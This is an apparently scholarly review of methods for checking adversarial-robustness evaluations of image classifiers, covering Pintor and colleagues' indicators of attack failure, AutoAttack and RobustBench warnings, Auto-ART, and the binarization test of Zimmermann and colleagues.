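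Automating the checks can make researchers less likely to skip them, but it cannot reveal flaws that the checks do not measure. Someone else has to attack the defense to find those. Carlini and colleagues thought these re-evaluations would remain valuable even if every defense paper followed all their recommendations. In 2019 they counted one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed a defense.

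## Six automated indicators of attack failure

A checklist helps only if evaluators run the checks and recognize a bad result. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned six common failures into tests that a program can run on an attack's gradients, losses and predictions. Each test, called an Indicator of Attack Failure (IoAF), gives a yes-or-no result for an image and comes with a suggested repair. They write an attack as a minimization, so a lower loss in their formulas is better for the attacker.

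### Unavailable gradients and unstable predictions

The first indicator, unavailable gradients, fires when the gradient at the original image is exactly zero or computing it causes an error. It needs no threshold. The usual causes are a layer without a derivative, which BPDA addresses, and a saturated softmax, which can be avoided by using a loss on the logits.

This test misses gradients that are wrong but not zero. It can also miss a fault that affects only some images, because Pintor and colleagues run it on ten random ones. On the ResNet-20 ballot classifier trained on Gray-C, 17.9 percent of the bubbles had a zero first gradient. A random sample of ten bubbles has a 14 percent chance ($0.821^{10}$) of including none of these. With fifty bubbles, the chance is below 0.01 percent.

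The second indicator, unstable predictions, measures how much the loss varies close to the image. The evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s$ random points within a small distance $r$, and averages the relative differences:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

$V$ is the average absolute difference between the loss at an image and the loss at neighboring points, as a percentage of the loss at the image. Pintor and colleagues use 100 points and a distance of 0.001, and the indicator fires when $V$ is at least 10 percent. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.3 on average at the neighboring points, $V$ is 15 percent. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the model's randomness. If the model is deterministic but its loss is jagged,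 the attacker averages over small random changes to the input instead.

Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same results on the nine models used to set it, because the average $V$ was 0.41 and 1.00 for the two models with unstable losses and at most about 0.03 for the other seven. But Pintor and colleagues then tested the indicators on these same models, and only two of them had unstable losses.

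A loss can also vary little while its gradient is useless. Suppose that at a distance $a$ from the image in some direction, the loss is

$$L(a) = 2 - a + 0.02\,\sin(2\pi a/0.001).$$

The attacker should move forward, because the overall slope is −1. The ripple changes the loss by only 1 percent, so the indicator does not trigger. But the slope of the ripple swings between about −126 and +126, and an attack with steps of 0.003 follows the ripple instead of the overall slope.

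Dividing by $L_0$ can cause false alarms. If the loss at a confidently classified image is 0.0010 and rises to 0.0012 nearby, $V$ is 20 percent even though nothing is wrong. Anyone who reimplements the test should also recheck the threshold, because the definition and the published pseudocode differ. The definition draws points from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$, but the pseudocode draws each pixel value from an interval of width $r$, which for a CIFAR-10 image gives changes with a typical length of $r\sqrt{3{,}072/12} = 16r$.

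### Silent success

The third indicator, silent success, fires when the last point of an attack is not adversarial but an earlier point was. The error is in returning the final iterate instead of the best point found. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. An evaluator can fix it without changing the library by wrapping the attack in code that records every step and keeps the best point. The wrapper is also a good precaution with later versions of these libraries.

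AutoAttack has a related problem, which is that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants the model's accuracy under attack. In a transfer attack, however, it discards an altered image that failed to fool the substitute model but might have fooled the target.

A silent success on a deterministic model proves that the evaluation overstated robustness, because the earlier point is an adversarial example. If the model is randomized, the evaluator first has to rule out that the attack succeeded there only by chance.

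### Incomplete optimization

The fourth indicator measures whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. Let $\hat{L}_i$ be the lowest loss found up to step $i$, which can only fall or stay level. For an attack with $n$ steps, the indicator compares the improvement in the last $k$ steps with the improvement over the whole run:

$$D(x) = \frac{\hat{L}_{n-k} - \hat{L}_n}{\hat{L}_0 - \hat{L}_n}.$$

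Pintor and colleagues set $k = 10$, and the indicator fires when $D$ is at least 1 percent. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0, the best loss ten steps before the end is 0.56, and the best loss at the end is 0.50. Then

$$D = \frac{0.56 - 0.50}{2.0 - 0.50} = \frac{0.06}{1.5} = 4\%,$$

so the indicator fires. The remedy is to run more steps or change the step size.

If the loss never changes, the formula gives 0/0. Pintor and colleagues report a $D$ of zero for a distilled network on which the attack got no usable gradient, so the indicator isn't triggered. An attack that made no progress therefore looks fully converged, and the evaluator has to rely on the first and sixth indicators to detect the failure.

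An oscillating attack can also pass. In the earlier example of a pixel that jumps between 0.010 and 0.020 without ever reaching 0.015, the best loss stops improving after the first few steps, so $D$ is zero even though a smaller step size would find the adversarial example.

The fixed ten-step window makes $D$ unreliable for both short and long attacks. In a ten-step attack, the window covers the whole run, so $D$ is 100 percent whenever the loss has fallen at all, even if it leveled off after three steps. If the loss falls at a constant rate throughout, $D$ is $10/n$, which is below 1 percent for attacks of more than 1,000 steps. Such an attack would pass even though its loss is still falling as fast as at the start. Making the window a fixed share of the run, such as the last tenth, would avoid both problems.

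### Transfer failure and unconstrained attack failure

The fifth indicator, transfer failure, applies when the attacker searches on a substitute for the defended model. Transfer attacks do this explicitly, but so does any attack that leaves out a detector or a preprocessing step. The indicator fires if the altered image fools the substitute but not the real defense. The fix is to use a substitute and a loss that account for every component of the defense, which Pintor and colleagues acknowledge they can't automate.

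This indicator is proposed to measure whether an attack is truly adaptive, but it does so only partly. If the attacker works directly on the full defense, the substitute and target are the same model, so the indicator cannot be triggered and can't detect an unsuitable loss.

The sixth indicator, unconstrained attack failure, fires if the attack fails even with no limits on the perturbation, when an adversarial example certainly exists. Pintor and colleagues attribute this failure to bad local minima, such as flat regions of the loss, and recommend changing the loss, which also requires human judgment.

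A simpler possible cause is that the attack's steps are too few or too small. The published pseudocode removes the projection but keeps the number of steps and the step size. One evaluation in the experiments used ten steps of 0.003, which can change a pixel value by at most 0.03. The budget was 0.031, so removing it did not let the attack change pixels any further. An evaluator should therefore check that the number of steps times the step size is at least 1, the full pixel range, before concluding that the loss is at fault.

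### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

1. The evaluator chooses the model, the attack with its settings, and the test images.
2. On a small random subset, the evaluator computes the indicators for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. If either fires on even one image, the evaluator repairs the problem before going on.
3. The evaluator runs the attack on all the images.
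4. The evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, applies the repairs, and repeats the attack on the affected images.
5. If none of these indicators fires but the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a small subset. A single failure is enough to report a problem.

The order saves computation, since a full attack is pointless if the gradients are useless. But the last rule is strict. If an unconstrained attack fails on 5 percent of images for some harmless reason, the chance of at least one failure in ten random images is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

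Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed even when no indicator fires. They compare the procedure to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Results on flawed evaluations

Pintor and colleagues reproduced the evaluations of seven defenses on 100 test images each. They already knew that six of the evaluations were wrong. Nobody had shown a problem with the evaluation of the seventh, Deep Neural Rejection, which came from a team that included several of the researchers who developed the indicators.

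The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent. Fractions such as 4/10 refer to the subset of ten images.

| Defense | Original attack | Indicators that fired on it | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 95 | Unavailable gradients; unconstrained failure (10/10) | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | Unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (23%); incomplete optimization (11%); unconstrained failure (4/10) | 35 | 28 | 9 |
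| Random input transformations | 32 | Unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimization (90%) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (3/10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77 | Incomplete optimization (74%); transfer failure (6%); unconstrained failure (8/10) | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | Transfer failure (78%) | 51 | 70 | 1 |
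| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (10/10) | 2 | 20 | 3 |

At least one indicator fired on every original evaluation, and the suggested repairs lowered accuracy to 9 percent or less in all seven cases.

Distillation trains a network whose softmax saturates, and switching the attack to the logits was enough to break it. The main text gives a budget of 0.5 for MNIST, the dataset used here. At that budget the gray-image limit rules out an accuracy of 95 percent, so no indicator would have been needed. The appendix gives a budget of 0.3, where the limit doesn't apply.

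The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so a tiny change to the input can switch many units on or off. On 23 percent of the images, the attack had a silent success, meaning it found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that failed. Returning the best point instead would have lowered accuracy from 67 to 44 percent with no other change to the attack. The full repair also used more steps and averaged gradients over 2,000 slightly altered copies of the input, which lowered accuracy to 9 percent. The fourth and sixth indicators still fired on a few images afterward, so the true accuracy may be lower.

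Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to behave differently. Its original evaluation is the one with ten steps of 0.003, so the fourth indicator would have flagged the attack however well it had converged. The attack had indeed failed, since 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48 to 0 percent. The three failures of the unconstrained attack probably had the same cause, since it could move no further than the original attack.

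Turning a Weakness into a Strength detects adversarial examples by measuring how much the model's decision changes around an image. Deep Neural Rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs. The original attacks on both defenses used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. Against Deep Neural Rejection, the repaired attack also had to avoid the rejection class.

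The JPEG defense compresses each image before classification, and Pintor and colleagues added a layer that makes the gradients misleading. Attacking this model directly produced an error, which triggered the first indicator and left accuracy at 85 percent. The 74 percent in the table comes from a transfer attack with DeepFool, which stops soon after it crosses the substitute's decision boundary. BPDA and a more confident attack reduced accuracy to 1 percent. The reported 78 percent of transfer failures can't be a share of the same 100 images as the 74 percent accuracy, because the indicator flags only images that the defense still classifies correctly. The two figures probably have different denominators.

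The APGD columns help show what the indicators add to a standard attack. APGD fails badly on some defense with each loss, but usually not on the same one. Counting an image as broken if either version succeeded would have given at most 3 percent accuracy on four of the seven defenses, without any diagnosis. On the other three (k-winners-take-all, random input transformations and JPEG compression), the repaired attack was clearly stronger than either version of APGD. These are the defenses with unstable or missing gradients, for which the indicators recommend EOT and BPDA.

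The results for Deep Neural Rejection also show a weakness of the DLR loss. This defense often gives nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes the denominator of the loss extremely small and the loss useless.

### Sound evaluations, malware and audio

There is much less evidence on false alarms. No indicator fired when Pintor and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps on an undefended WideResNet and an adversarially trained network. The WideResNet result is not very informative because the attack succeeded on every image. The adversarially trained network kept 48 percent accuracy, so it does test whether the indicators fire when an attack fails because the network is robust.

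Pintor and colleagues also tested three models outside image classification:

- MalConv is a neural network that detects Windows malware from the bytes of a program. The attack changes the structure of a malicious program but preserves what it does. MalConv still detected 26 percent of 100 altered programs. The indicators reported unavailable gradients, silent success on 12 percent of the programs, and unconstrained failure on three of ten.
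- Drebin detects Android malware with a linear model. The attacker may only add objects to an application. The model still detected 58 percent of the malware after 5 additions and none after 25. No indicator fired.
- An audio network recognizes four spoken words. PGD altered the spectrograms, and Pintor and colleagues converted them back to sound and tested them again. Accuracy fell from 99 to 0 percent, and no indicator fired.

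The indicators needed little adaptation. For MalConv, the second indicator had to sample points in the network's internal representation of bytes, because distances between raw byte values are meaningless. Pintor and colleagues name the fixes for this evaluation but don't report the accuracy after applying them. Returning the best point would lower accuracy from 26 to 14 percent.

Only the adversarially trained network and Drebin with 5 additions kept some accuracy under an attack that appears sound. The indicators raised no false alarms in these two cases, but two cases are so few that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

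### Six models that failed the sixth indicator

The strongest reason to suspect false alarms is a test on six other CIFAR-10 models, published by Stutz, Carmon, Sehwag, Wu, Ding and Rebuffi, each with colleagues. Pintor and colleagues attacked these models using APGD with a budget of 8/255. Only the sixth indicator triggered, and it did so on all six models.

| Model | Accuracy, APGD-CE | Accuracy, APGD-DLR | Unconstrained failures, APGD-CE | Unconstrained failures, APGD-DLR |
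|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 90% | 90% | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Carmon | 59% | 55% | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Sehwag | 62% | 57% | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Wu | 62% | 59% | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Ding | 47% | 49% | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| Rebuffi | 64% | 65% | 4/10 | 5/10 |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all of these evaluations are unreliable, although at the start of their experiments section they write only that the robustness claims might be unreliable.

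The unconstrained attacks undoubtedly missed adversarial examples. But the published accuracies come from attacks limited to 8/255, which may not have missed many. An unconstrained search can get stuck far from the original image, in regions that a limited attack never enters.

The attacks on the model of Stutz and colleagues probably failed. The model learns to give altered images low confidence so that a threshold can reject them, and an attack that ignores this mechanism may fail at any budget. All ten unconstrained attacks failed with both losses. The model's accuracy of 90 percent is also far above that of the other five models.

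For these five models, the evidence points more toward a false alarm. The adversarially trained network that passed the sixth indicator was attacked with PGD, not APGD, so unconstrained APGD is not known to work on any comparable model. APGD normally derives its first step from the budget, and a poor choice of step size when there is no budget could make it fail on all five. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained defense to zero in seven steps at a very large budget.

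Results from the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests every model with the full AutoAttack and flags suspicious results, support this reading (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). In 2021 the leaderboard already included models by Carmon, Sehwag, Ding, Rebuffi and their colleagues, and none had a flag. Square Attack had therefore found very few adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

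A more recent table by Talluri, based on a March 2026 leaderboard snapshot, lists two models by Rebuffi and colleagues, with 66.56 and 64.58 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Either figure is consistent with the 64 and 65 percent in the table above, which were measured on 100 images and so have a standard error of almost five points. The agreement rules out a large gap between APGD and AutoAttack, but the two attacks could still share a weakness. Talluri's AutoAttack figures also wouldn't show whether an attack designed for the model later succeeded.

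The results for the two APGD versions show that neither is a perfect attack. If both used the same 100 images, APGD-CE missed at least four adversarial examples on the Carmon model and at least five on the Sehwag model. Errors of this size are a good reason to combine attacks, but they are much smaller than the errors in the seven flawed evaluations.

The sixth indicator is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not conclusive. A useful next step is to run PGD on the same images with increasing budgets and enough steps to cross the pixel range. If accuracy falls to zero, the problem was probably specific to unconstrained APGD. If it levels off above zero, the loss or the gradients need checking.

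### AutoAttack's warnings and the RobustBench flag

AutoAttack also has built-in checks, which were added in September 2021 according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. They warn the user when the standard attacks may be unsuitable for a model. The checks follow RobustBench's three restrictions, which generally require a model to have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimization loop while classifying. The first two checks cover much the same problems as the first two indicators, but AutoAttack only prints a warning and leaves the user to fix the problem.

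RobustBench's flag is based on comparing attack results, not on inspecting the model. AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, on the images that the three gradient attacks failed to break. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (more than 20 new adversarial examples on 10,000 test images), AutoAttack prints a warning and RobustBench flags the model.

The flag came from a single case, a k-winners-take-all network with an originally reported accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50 percent, and Square accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40 percent. The network was the only flagged model among more than 120 evaluations in 2021.

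Pintor and colleagues object that black-box attacks take a lot of computation and may fail, while their indicators find the same problems from the gradient attack alone. The extra computation matters little to anyone who already uses AutoAttack, since it includes Square. The flag also has an advantage over the sixth indicator, because every image that triggers it comes with an adversarial example within the budget.

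The second and stronger objection is that a missing flag is not reassuring for a randomized model. Black-box attacks can be weak against ensembles that switch between networks at random, so Square may not beat the gradient attacks even when those are failing. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such an ensemble and reports 90.8 percent accuracy under the full AutoAttack but 18.2 percent under an adaptive attack. RobustBench excludes randomized models from its leaderboard.

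Adaptive AutoAttack, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021, automates the search for a better attack by trying many combinations of attacks, settings and losses on a given defense. According to Pintor and colleagues, it outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but takes much more computation. It could find the right loss without anyone identifying the failure first. But if every combination fails, the evaluator learns little about why, so the indicators remain useful.

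The indicators are available as open-source code built on SecML, a Python library for testing machine-learning models. Pintor and colleagues urged other attack libraries and benchmarks to adopt them. A general attack library may not run these checks by default.

### Auto-ART

The most ambitious recent tool is Auto-ART, which Talluri released in 2026. It screens a model for gradient masking before running more than 50 kinds of attacks. The screening is meant to save time by directing the later attacks, but the evidence that it works is weak.

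Talluri calls the main masking signal FOSC, after the stationarity gap of Wang and colleagues, but the formula is only the average length of the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y_i)\|_2.$$

The tool's first signal includes neither the perturbation nor the budget, so it can't measure how far an attack is from a stationary point. A value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. A network whose gradients are all zero scores 0 and passes, although this is the clearest form of masking. The tool also compares white-box with black-box attacks and measures how much the gradients change under noise, and it is supposed to require two of the three signals to flag a model. The two extra signals might catch masking that the first one misses, but the tool would then flag the model only if both of them did.

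Gradient length was also an unreliable indicator of gradient masking in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. A threshold of 0.1 would have missed at least one masked network and flagged at least one undefended network that PGD breaks easily.

Talluri's abstract gives 92 percent as the share of flagged configurations that were really masked. In the appendix, it is instead the share of known masked configurations that the screening detected (11 of 12), with a stated confidence interval of 64 to 100 percent. Talluri also chose the threshold to reach at least 92 percent on these same 12 configurations, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would work on new ones. The ablation study also contradicts this result, because gradient length alone detected only 75 percent there.

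The screening's false-alarm rate has not been measured, but one of its flags looks like a false alarm. It flagged two of ten RobustBench models, including one trained with the method of Wong and colleagues. That model has 43.21 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and Wong and colleagues had measured 46.06 percent with PGD. A three-point gap is ordinary and suggests no serious masking. The flagged models' low accuracy could simply mean that they are less robust, though Talluri considers it consistent with unreliable gradients.

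A second score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, is meant to estimate robustness without any attack. It compares the average distance between classes, $d_{\text{inter}}$, with the average spread within each class, $d_{\text{intra}}$, in the network's last hidden layer:

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator and a limit that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On the ten models, its ranking agreed closely with AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of 0.82. All ten were trained for robustness, however. Ordinary training also separates the classes, so an undefended network might score well despite having no robustness, and the test included no such network.

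The claim that this score is 30 times faster than AutoAttack is also questionable, because the reported figures conflict. One passage compares 12 seconds with 360 seconds, a factor of 30. The table of run times lists 11.8 seconds for the score and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest network, a factor of about 460, but still reports a speedup of 30.2. At least one of these figures must be wrong.

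## Testing an attack where adversarial examples are known to exist

When an attack fails on a new defense, the evaluator doesn't know whether there were any adversarial examples to find. The evaluator can remove this uncertainty by also running the attack on a model where the answer is already known. Researchers have done this with models they deliberately broke, with copies of a defense in which they planted an adversarial example, and with networks small enough for a program to determine exactly whether adversarial examples exist.

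### Deliberately broken models

Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019 that anyone designing a new attack should first try it on models known to be insecure or deliberately built to be. They warned that it is easy to design an attack that doesn't work on any model. If such an attack fails on a new defense, researchers learn nothing about the defense.

The simplest test is to run the attack on an ordinary undefended network. At the usual perturbation budgets, such a network has adversarial examples for nearly every image, so an attack that fails there is faulty. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows that the attack's code works but not that the attack will still work when the new defense alters the gradients. For example, PGD easily breaks an ordinary network but never leaves its starting point on the same network with rounded logits.

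A more useful broken model shares the parts of the defense that could make an attack fail. If the defense contains a non-differentiable layer, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding that layer to an undefended network and checking that the attack still succeeds. If the defense has a constant that should make attacks harder, the evaluator can set it to a value at which the defense shouldn't work and check that the attack succeeds. The evaluator still has to judge whether the broken model resembles the real defense closely enough.

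### The binarization test, step by step

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed the binarization test, which replaces only the last layer of the defense. They compare it to a software unit test, a small program that checks one component on a case with a known answer. The six indicators of Pintor and colleagues are based on observing an attack as it runs, mostly its gradients and losses. The binarization test needs only the attack's result, so it also works for attacks that use no gradients.

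Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. For a test image $x_c$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the test works as follows.

1. The evaluator draws $N_i$ random inner points, which lie closer to $x_c$ than $\xi\epsilon$ for some $\xi$ below 1, and adds $x_c$ itself to this set.
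2. The evaluator draws $N_b$ boundary points at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$.
3. The evaluator runs all these points through $f^*$ and records their features.
4. The evaluator trains a linear two-class readout $g$ on the features, with label 0 for the inner points and label 1 for the boundary points. If $g$ can't classify every one of them correctly, the evaluator skips this image.
5. The evaluator combines the two parts into a new classifier, $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, and runs the original attack on $h$ from $x_c$ with the original budget.

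The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an input that is within the budget and that $h$ assigns to class 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

Step 4 guarantees that an adversarial example exists. The readout gives $x_c$ the label 0 and every boundary point the label 1. A boundary point is within the budget, and $h$ labels it differently from $x_c$, so it is an adversarial example. An attack that fails on $h$ has therefore missed at least one.

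In the simplest case, the model's features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The evaluator plants one point at a corner of the allowed box, with the perturbation $\epsilon s$, where each of the 3,072 entries of $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The score $s \cdot \delta$ separates the planted point from the inner points. It equals $3{,}072\,\epsilon$ at the planted point, while for inner points drawn uniformly with $\xi = 0.95$ it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $30\,\epsilon$. The gradient of this score is $s$ everywhere, so FGSM reaches the planted point exactly in one step, while random noise has practically no chance of getting near it. If PGD misses a planted point in a real defense, either something in $f^*$ misleads the attack or the attack itself is faulty.

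With a single planted point, a perfect linear readout exists whenever that point's features lie outside the convex hull of the inner points' features, meaning that they are not a weighted average of the inner points' features. This usually holds when there are hundreds of features. It fails if the defense maps the planted point to the same features as an inner point, which might happen if a preprocessing step rounds away small changes. The evaluator should therefore report how many images the test skipped.

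Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the readout's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original classifier's. Without this step, the copy of a defense whose large logits saturate the softmax might not have that flaw, and a weak attack could then pass the test.

### Measuring and tuning the difficulty

A high test score means little if the planted region is so large that any attack would find it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also attack $h$ with random points from the allowed region, using about as many points as the real attack uses queries. They call the share of images on which this works the random attack success rate. An attack that scores 0.97 has found something difficult if this rate is 2 percent, but the score is nearly worthless if the rate is 90 percent.

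Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout has to give label 0 to more of the region, while adding boundary points makes it easier, since each one is another adversarial example to find. The test is also harder when the boundary points are at the corners of the box rather than elsewhere on its surface.

The most direct control is where the readout puts its decision boundary. Many boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, and shifting one toward the planted point shrinks the adversarial region. A parameter $\kappa$ sets how far along the way from the closest inner point to the planted point the boundary lies. (The definition in the paper describes $\kappa$ as the distance from the planted point, which would reverse its effect, but the reported results and an accompanying note fit the reading used here.)

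In the pixel example, the closest of 999 inner points has a score of about $100\,\epsilon$. An attack that moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ loses $2\epsilon$ of score for each value it moves in the wrong direction. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the decision boundary is at about $1{,}586\,\epsilon$, so the attack can get up to 743 of the 3,072 directions wrong and still succeed. With $\kappa = 0.999$, the boundary is at about $3{,}069\,\epsilon$, and two wrong directions make the attack fail. Real features are not linear in the pixels, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but they show how demanding the test can become.

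Zimmermann and colleagues varied $\kappa$ and compared three attacks on a defense proposed by Mustafa and colleagues. On the real defense, the original PGD attack left 32.32 percent accuracy, APGD left 8.16 percent and FAB left 0.71 percent. As the decision boundary moved toward the planted point, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, along with the random success rate, while the score of FAB, the strongest attack on the real defense, stayed at 1.0. This is the most direct evidence that the score tracks an attack's strength, though it comes from only one defense.

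A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it, which may happen if the planted example is harder to find than the real defense's adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest configuration and easing it until the attack succeeds on almost every image. If no configuration allows this, the attack fails the test. If one does, the evaluator compares the attack's score with the random success rate at that setting. A small difference is strong evidence that the attack is poor.

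The procedure's weak point is that the evaluator keeps making the test easier until the attack passes. Only the comparison with random sampling prevents a meaningless pass, and there is no set threshold for how much better the attack must do. Anyone comparing two attacks should at least use the same settings for both.

The main experiments used nearly the same settings for every defense, with 512 CIFAR-10 images, 999 inner points, one planted corner point, $\kappa = 0.999$, and a gap of 5 percent of the budget between the inner and boundary points. The random attack sampled 200 points from inside the box and 200 from its corners. Including the corners raised its success rate considerably, which gave a more realistic picture of the difficulty. But 400 samples are few, so a random success rate near zero shows only that the planted region is not large.

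### Two versions for defenses with detectors

When a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, a successful attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues run two versions of the test on such defenses, and an attack has to pass both.

In the regular version, the evaluator draws boundary points again and again until the detector accepts one, and plants that one. An undetected adversarial example then exists by construction. The detector itself stays unchanged, since retraining it could be difficult. (Anyone who uses the published pseudocode should check this step. It defines an output of 1 as "detected", but then keeps only boundary points with an output of 1.)

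A feature-matching attack on a detector pulls the internal features of the altered image toward those of a natural image from another class, because the detector is unlikely to reject an input with natural-looking features. The two-class copy has no natural images of another class, so the evaluator adds reference points that the detector accepts and the readout assigns to class 1. These points lie outside the allowed region, at 1.75 times the budget in these experiments.

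The regular version of the test can pass an attack that ignores the detector. The designers tuned the detector for the original classification problem, and it may rarely reject anything on the new one. If an attack always fools the readout and the detector rejects 2 percent of the results, the attack scores 0.98 even though it does nothing to avoid detection.

The inverted version closes this gap by reversing the detector's decisions. The evaluator plants a point that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it finds a rejected input that fools the readout. An attack that ignores the detector, like the one in the example, would now score about 0.02. An attack that takes the detector into account can optimize for rejection as easily as for acceptance.

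### Results for thirteen defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, all designed to resist perturbations with a limited $\ell_\infty$ norm. Eight had a linear last layer and three had detectors. The other two needed small adaptations. One used an ensemble of readouts, so the team trained an ensemble of two-class readouts. The other assigned an image to the nearest of several fixed class prototypes, so the team kept two of the prototypes and retrained the layer that maps features to them.

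Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses. For each defense, the team compared the original attack with a later one that lowered the defense's accuracy by at least 12 points.

| Original attack | Later attack | Number of defenses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | Passed the test | 7 | Thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, the defenses of Sarkar and Yang |
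| Failed the test | Failed the test but broke the defense | 4 | Adversarial Interpolation, the defense of Mustafa |
| Passed the test | Passed the test | 2 | Feature Scatter, the defense of Sen |

The original evaluations of eleven defenses scored below the pass mark. According to the paper's abstract, stronger attacks on these defenses pass, but this is true for only seven of the eleven.

The two defenses that nobody had broken before are the most convincing cases, because their test results were predictions. In 2021, Sarkar and colleagues proposed a training method and reported 60.15 percent accuracy under attack. Their attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, meaning it found the planted example for only one image in 25.

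This led Zimmermann and colleagues to inspect the evaluation code, where they found a fault in how it handled batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales its inputs using a mean and a variance. It computes these from the current batch during training and should use fixed, stored values afterward. The evaluation code had not frozen these layers, so the model's behavior changed during the attack. The team froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The new attack scored 1.0 on the test and reduced the accuracy of the real defense to at most 1 percent. Because the team made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

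The second case was a detector by Yang and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 99 percent. The original attack targeted only the classifier. It scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, roughly what we would expect if the attack usually fooled the readout and the detector rejected about 70 percent of the results. The team wrote a PGD attack that raises the classification loss and matches the features of a natural image. This attack scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy to below 12 percent.

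A failed test does not by itself show that a defense is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, where an error in line 9 means the proof doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true. In these two cases, the defenses did turn out to be weak. But all thirteen original evaluations had overstated robustness, so we can't use them to estimate how often a sound evaluation fails the test.

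### Two missed flaws

The test let two weak evaluations pass. The paper calls them false positives, and in the terms used here they are missed flaws.

In the evaluation of an ensemble by Sen and colleagues, the attack got a perfect score and had no fault, but the evaluation code called it with the wrong label. The code made the attack move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. If the model already misclassifies an image, moving away from its prediction can restore the right answer. Suppose a model misclassifies 25 of 100 unaltered images and the attack accidentally corrects 10 of them. The evaluation then counts these 10 as robust, although the attacker could have succeeded by leaving them unaltered.

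The binarization test can't reveal this error because $h$ always classifies the unaltered image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. The evaluators could have prevented it by applying the zero-budget rule and counting every image the model misclassifies without an attack as broken.

The other missed flaw was in Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training by Zhang and Wang. The test was too easy, since random sampling succeeded on more than 75 percent of the images even after the team raised the number of inner points from 999 to 9,999. They suspect that many more inner points would make the test hard enough. An evaluator who looked at the random success rate would have treated this result as inconclusive. Measuring the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations takes less compute and also flags this defense.

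The design of the test creates further blind spots:

- Maximizing the cross-entropy can lead an attack astray with ten classes but not with two, so an attack that fails for this reason can still pass the test.
- The copy loses any flaw that sits in the replaced layer or after it. If a defense rounds its final logits, the evaluator has to apply the same rounding to the new readout.
- Some attacks can't run on the two-class copy unchanged, such as those that use the DLR loss.

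Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be difficult or impossible to adapt to some designs, such as classifiers based on the likelihoods of generative models. They ask the creators of unusual defenses to develop their own tests with planted examples.

### Attacks that broke a defense but failed the test

Four of the later attacks broke the defenses they targeted but scored below 0.95 on the test. This can happen because the real defense may have so many adversarial examples that even a mediocre attack finds one for most images, while the test plants a single example in a very small region. The adversarial examples these attacks found are valid regardless of the test score.

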